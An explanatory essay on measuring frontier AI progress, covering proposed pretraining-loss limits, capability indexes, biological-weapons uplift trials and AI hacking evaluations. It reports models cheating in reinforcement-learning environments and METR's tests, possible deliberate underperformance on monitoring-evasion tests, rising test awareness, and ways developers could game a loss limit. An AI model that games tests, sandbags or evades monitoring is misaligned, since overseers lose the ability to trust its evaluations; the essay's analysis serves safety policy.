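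SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, so California could change them soon. State officials are already considering broader rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The compute threshold would matter less under such a system, but inspectors could not examine every model equally closely. A workable compromise would be to select companies by their total research spending or compute, require them to test their most capable models regardless of size, and keep an EU-style power to designate exceptions.

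## Pretraining loss and capability indexes as limits on development

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that AI companies usually keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that rival companies should use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards, including limits on development. On 4 December Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's own loss curve and arguing that loss alone would make a poor limit.

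Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because it falls when a company finds a better training method, even if the number of operations stays the same. Loss would therefore reflect the efficiency gains that let Anthropic advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

### How loss and perplexity work

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. For example, in the line of code "return total / count", the model's loss on "count" depends on the probability it gave "count" after reading "return total /".

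| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| return | 50% | 0.69 |
| total | 10% | 2.30 |
| / | 50% | 0.69 |
| count | 80% | 0.22 |

Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average over all N tokens in the text:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The loss L in this example is 0.98, and one badly predicted token accounts for more than half of it. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

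Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because a program can store likely tokens in short codes and unlikely ones in long codes. Storing 100 tokens of text takes about 131 bits at a loss of 0.91 and about 110 bits at a loss of 0.76.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki thinks most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on an enormous body of text. If he is right, better prediction should come before new abilities, including abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pretraining loss would also be equally informative whether people or AI systems had done the research.

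OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The figures below for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The perplexities assume the usual natural logarithms.

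| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The curve extends to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A company at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

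*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki doesn't know what new abilities models will have. He also expects them to become more aware of when they are being tested, and the main ways of checking their alignment to become less effective. Developers would therefore commit to not crossing a limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. OpenAI employees said afterwards that this was not yet a specific proposal.

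The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the curve. Loss may indicate that new abilities are coming, but researchers would still need other tests to find out whether these were better mathematics or better hacking.

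### How an index puts many tests on one scale

Kaplan's main evidence against loss comes from a capability index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a model's score on a test as depending on the gap between the model's ability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is how sharply the test separates models of similar ability.

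Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together from the scores, because neither is known in advance. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. X's ability is then one unit above the first test's difficulty and one unit below the second's. Model Y has taken only the second test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty and is one unit above X's. The formula predicts that Y would score 88% on the first test. With hundreds of real scores, no set of values fits exactly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest.

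This overlap lets the index compare models that took mostly different tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers fix two points on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for a mathematics index meant for comparison with the ECI. Anthropic calls its internal index the AECI, and METR has one called the MCI.

### What loss leaves out

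Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss but are 15.5 points apart on the capability index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. The gap is smaller among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

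In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each model's base model and fitted an equation that predicts the ECI score from that loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

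If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a limit is in force. A company that could no longer improve its pretraining would presumably move staff and compute to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than it was when companies were free to work on both. But Ivanov points out that halving the speed might be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

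Some evidence supports loss as a measure of capability. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and also scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Problems arise when loss is used as the only limit on development.

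### Ways around a limit

A company can raise its model's loss without making the model less useful. Suppose a developer alters a base model to take a tenth of the probability from every token and spread it evenly over the vocabulary. Loss rises by about −ln 0.9, or 0.1, which would move a model from 0.69 to 0.79 and out of Pachocki's window. But the tokens keep the same ranking, so a model that always picks the most likely token would write the same text. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

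An inspector with access to the model would easily catch such crude tricks. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks a developer could also change the number by using a slightly different mix of training data or a different test format. An inspector would find it harder to object to these choices, because the developer might have made them for ordinary research reasons.

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities people care about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a particular dataset. That seems right for accidental gaming. Companies have so far had reason only to lower their loss, so they have probably reported it honestly, but a limit would reverse that incentive once it took effect.

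Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could make training more dangerous because companies would do more reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to cheat if a task has a flaw that lets cheating score well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated constantly in METR's tests, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that behaviour came from flawed environments.

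This objection applies mainly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's wording includes "other measurements", one of which could cover reinforcement learning. Stein-Perlman objects that a company could keep discovering better methods while the models it trains are limited, so progress could build up and arrive all at once when somebody lifts or ignores the limit. Extra measurements would not fix this problem. He would rather cap compute or require a delay before deployment.

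Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first measure would have placed o3 above GPT-4.5. The second is closer than loss to Pachocki's concern, since his limit is meant to stop models from outgrowing the tools that monitor them.

But these measures of overall ability require a finished model, whereas a developer can measure loss before any reinforcement learning. They can also be gamed in their own way, because a company could test its model with poor tools or too little time to think, and a model that can evade monitoring might do badly on purpose. A company trying to stay under limits on several measures would at least have to distort all of them.

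### Comparing one company with another

Pachocki wants a measure that works across companies, but loss per token depends on how each company's tokenizer divides text. If one company's tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,300, two models can give the whole text the same probability, with a total loss of 910, and still report different losses per token. The first company reports 0.91 and the second reports 0.70, which is already at the edge of the window.

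Davidmanheim says that OpenAI and Anthropic differ in this way, and that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit because its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word. OpenAI's employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and they seem to be right, because dividing the total by characters instead of tokens gives both companies in the example the same result. Ivanov made a similar adjustment to compare open models from different developers.

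A harder problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, which it can't show to competitors. Code with many repeated patterns is easier to predict, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures would differ even if they used the same tokenizer and had equally good models. oaoage reports that Kaplan therefore considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable. Publishing a common test set would not help for long, because companies' training data might soon include it.

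An outside body could keep a secret test set and run it on every company's base models. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's proposal names no such body. Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. Until something like that exists, a common limit would depend on numbers that companies report themselves and outsiders can't check, much as compute thresholds do for closed models.

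### Loss and the indexes sped up at different times

OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, depending on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration. The mismatch is odd if loss drives ability the way Pachocki describes.

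Two years earlier, by contrast, capability growth sped up while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. The best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. Someone watching only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and the indexes alone would not have revealed the revival of pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new figures as rare evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining still had room to improve.

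Three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer, for example by working through a problem over thousands of tokens. Index scores depend on both skills, because the underlying tests don't limit the length of answers, while loss measures only prediction. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, the indexes could have risen steadily throughout.

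That account fits o1, which gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no change in loss. But it also requires the gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up, which would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved compute and researchers from reasoning to pretraining.

The break in the loss curve could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts the curve's shape, partly because OpenAI measures loss on code. Newer models train on more code, so they could get much better at predicting it without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov tested part of this idea by measuring open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The results correlated strongly across the three, and his estimate of progress at a fixed loss barely changed. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, whose training data may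 have changed in other ways.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss on each. If the curve isn't corrected, the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

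Anthropic's loss curve gives some independent evidence that the change is real. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that one reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so the faster decline contrasted less with earlier years.

### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

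A deeper objection to all these comparisons of speed is that no scale of AI ability has equal units. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same gain in ability as going from 140 to 150.

The choice of scale can change how progress looks. In the following hypothetical example, an AI's ability rises by one unit a year, its time horizon doubles with each unit, and it takes the same test every year.

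| Year | Ability on an index | Time horizon | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 16 hours | 95% |

All three columns describe the same AI, but its progress is steady on the index, speeds up in hours and slows down on the test. Real figures can be just as confusing. METR's estimates rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was about 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

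Doublings may not be the right unit either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that some tenfold increases take a much smaller gain in ability than others. An index has a similar weakness, because it rests on the assumption that moving from 50% to 73% on a test is as large a gain as moving from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well but space the models differently. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

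The objection is sound, but some comparisons of speed are still valid. If one company takes a year to go from 130 to 140 and another takes six months, the second was twice as fast over that range, whatever the scale's spacing, because both covered the same range. OpenAI went from 127 with GPT-4o to 142.5 with o1 in about seven months. Anthropic took eight months to go from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI therefore covered all of Anthropic's range and more in less time, which is true on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

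By the same reasoning, OpenAI does seem to have sped up in 2024, even if Epoch AI's "almost twice as fast" is too precise. Epoch AI's figure compares an early stretch of the scale with a later one, so uneven units could distort it. But if uneven units explained the acceleration, every company should seem to speed up on reaching the same score. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, after they had passed the scores at which OpenAI's trend changed.

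This objection also mostly doesn't affect METR's finding about loss, if the finding is read as a claim about prediction. Measuring perplexity instead of loss would change the acceleration from sevenfold to roughly six and a half times. But the finding doesn't show that AI became more capable seven times faster, because nobody knows how much ability a 0.01 fall in loss corresponds to when loss is 0.90 or 0.70.

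Uneven units matter less for a limit than for a forecast, because a limit only has to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The measure behind it therefore only needs to rank models correctly. Loss put GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, which is a bigger problem for Pachocki's proposal than any doubt about units.

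## Biological-weapons thresholds and the test of real assistance

Training compute and pretraining loss describe a model as a whole, not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The leading AI companies therefore also have safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that tie safeguards to specific abilities. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Biology was the first area in which Anthropic and OpenAI turned on stricter safeguards because a model might have reached a threshold.

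### What the frameworks say

Anthropic's framework originally sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Level 3 includes classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and extra security against model theft. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses the levels only to describe existing protections. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid for future models, so it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

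OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", though Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches one.

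The OpenAI rows below use the framework's April 2025 wording. The Google DeepMind row uses the wording from the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Threshold | Who would get help | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" them make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the team lacks |
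| OpenAI, High | Novices with some relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI can do everything itself | Enable a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind | Threat actors | Provide "meaningful uplift" that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Nearly all of these thresholds depend on uplift, so a model can cross one by helping a beginner, even if it is worse than every expert. It can also outscore experts on an exam without crossing one, if beginners can't use its answers. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is closer to human parity, because it depends on whether a model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

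Measuring uplift also requires choosing a baseline. If testers compared each new model with the one before, a long series of small improvements might never count as significant. Ten models that each raised a novice's chance of success by 20% would together raise it about sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for new weapons by suggesting a comparison with the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021. None of the thresholds gives a number for "significant" or "meaningful", so the companies have to decide case by case.

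### The safeguard decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, drew on evidence including knowledge tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon. The plans averaged 63% with Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but not that it had done so.

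That was enough to require stricter safeguards under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time. A model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so the company needed evidence of safety to avoid applying the stricter ones.

In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned that they expected coming models to reach the High threshold (Fortune, 2025). In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software, as High in biology. The company's evidence came mainly from tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving, and from assessments by outside specialists. OpenAI called the decision a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

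A simple calculation shows why a company might act on such weak evidence. If safeguards cost C and would prevent expected harm H when a model really is dangerous, they are worth having whenever the probability p that it is dangerous satisfies

p > C / H.

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million in lost sales and blocked research, and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. They are worthwhile if p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 0.2%, so the company would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the model is safe before leaving them off. OpenAI has since reasoned similarly about hacking, concluding in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability.

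Classifiers also block legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

Because the companies acted without proof, May and July 2025 mark only when two of them stopped being confident that their models were below a threshold. A model may have crossed it earlier, later or not at all. More than a year later, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that the company may spend less time on the question once the relevant safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of its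 staff, but as a result nobody may ever establish when AI first gave novices significant help.

### Beating virologists on questions

In 2025, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with the Center for AI Safety and others to develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which became one of the best-known pieces of evidence. It asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment might have failed. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions matched to their specialties. METR (2026) notes that o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

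Both scores look low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the test-taker selects every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, somebody who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets 0.78^6, or about 23%, of the questions right. Somebody who is right 87% of the time gets about 43%. A much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements can therefore double the score.

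The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. It also tests the model alone, whereas the frameworks' thresholds concern people using the model, who might ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a bad answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on the VCT and other biology tasks that people can do at a computer. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet. On a second test, about laboratory work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. The AI-assisted VCT score is higher than the experts' 22% from 2025, although the two groups may not have answered the same questions.

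Across all the tasks, the study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure, and it suggests that beginners can get useful help from a model on question-answering tasks.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site of whether AI also helps beginners with physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt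 five tasks that together stood in for the stages of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. In the table, p is the chance that the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group if AI made no difference.

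| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The first row shows no sign of uplift, but it is based on nine successes, and one more in the AI group would have made the two groups equal. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

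Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped people get further, but it is weaker than the main result would have been, because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

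Modest help with each step could add up over a long project. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. The trial doesn't directly support such a large effect, because the groups completed the core tasks at nearly the same rate, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future study found a fivefold uplift, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

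### Why the tests disagree

Participants in the laboratory used models that included o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists. The results differ partly because experts write the benchmark questions, which already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners are worse at spotting wrong answers. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but got them right no more often.

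Some laboratory skills are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands and what a healthy sample looks like. Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group came to see AI as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

Poor use of AI may also have mattered. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to show a model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Novices also did well with AI in the computer-based study, which suggests that getting answers out of a model is only part of the difficulty. The tasks and probably some of the models differed between the studies, so comparing them doesn't show how much each explanation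 contributes.

The trial was close to a direct test of the thresholds for novices, since most participants were students and half came from biological fields. It included Opus 4, for which Anthropic had turned on Level 3 safeguards a month earlier. The results don't show that turning them on was a mistake. An uplift of two and a half times is within the trial's margin of error, so even if the results had been available in May, they could not have given a company the strong evidence of safety it needed.

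The trial could either overstate or understate the danger. A real attempt would be much harder, because participants were given a laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and a determined person might work for longer than eight weeks.

The age of the models is a clearer reason to think the trial may understate the uplift that current models provide. GPT-5 arrived only in the later part of the trial, and every model the participants used is now more than a year old. Newer models make fewer mistakes and interpret images better, so they could remove some of the obstacles participants faced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Uplift could now be much larger if poor advice was the main obstacle, but better models may have changed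 little if the main obstacle was participants' lack of manual skill.

### Uplift results and decisions in 2026

Anthropic's trials in 2026 found that newer models gave people more help with written work. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, people prepared a virology procedure on paper. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet. Fewer errors should improve the chance of success, but a plan with four critical failures would presumably still not work.

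By then most of the difficult decisions concerned the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic had added an early version in March 2025. According to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it covered models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to track its main concern better, and it now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts.

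Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Under the 2025 wording, that might have been enough to cross the threshold.

There is a case for the new wording, though the change could look like moving the goalposts. Almost any good research tool speeds up a well-funded team, so a threshold based on speeding up experts would soon cover ordinary scientific software. A model that can replace a specialist the team could not otherwise recruit poses a more specific danger. Anthropic also restricted access to more kinds of biological research on Mythos 5 despite its verdict, so the decision made less practical difference than the wording suggests.

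In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert), a score no model has yet received. The biologists' median was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

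Another exercise gave five teams 16 hours to devise a defence for crops against an imaginary disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. The AI's help came uncomfortably close to substituting for expertise, at least for planning. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 stays below the threshold rests on weaknesses that other testers reported, including few original ideas, overconfidence, and errors that only experts tended to catch.

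Such small exercises can't support a precise conclusion. An outside review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to use more people in its tests, develop new ones with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google DeepMind's April 2026 update, similarly criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

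The November results for Mythos 5.2 show that teams can work much faster with a model and still produce reports that score low for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so these estimates imply speed-ups of about 7.5 and 4.2 times. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

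Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the threshold for new weapons, but complains that the company hasn't explained what result would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Setting a numerical cutoff beforehand would make the verdict easier to check, but the cutoff could go out of date as the tests change, and a developer might aim to stay just below it.

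It is also unclear whom the tests should focus on. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the cases included state-backed research groups. Such people already have the laboratory skills that novices in the Active Site trial lacked, so a small trial of beginners is weak evidence of how much AI would help them.

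They are also harder to exclude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Checking applicants should keep out most novices, but a state-backed laboratory may have the credentials and published research of a legitimate applicant.

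## The rise in hacking ability in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to be able to fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

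Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to general users on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

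The arrival of professional-level hacking by AI is a good test of which measures of AI progress gave warning, because it matters for risk and outsiders can date it to within a few months.

### How testers measure hacking ability

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. An attacker needs both, and a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

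The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are simple to score but soon become too easy. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 exercises from Cybench, a public set, and found that it succeeded in all ten attempts at each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has harder exercises, including expert-level ones that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

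A model that does well on separate exercises may still fail at a whole attack, which requires taking many steps in the right order and recovering from mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes such failures as common. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated company networks. A full attack on one of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

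Success at hacking a whole network can appear suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each equally likely to succeed, and one failure ends it.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rose from 90% to 98%, the improvement would look modest on separate exercises, but the whole attack would be about 15 times as likely to succeed. In real attempts, a failed step doesn't always end the attack, since the model can often retry it.

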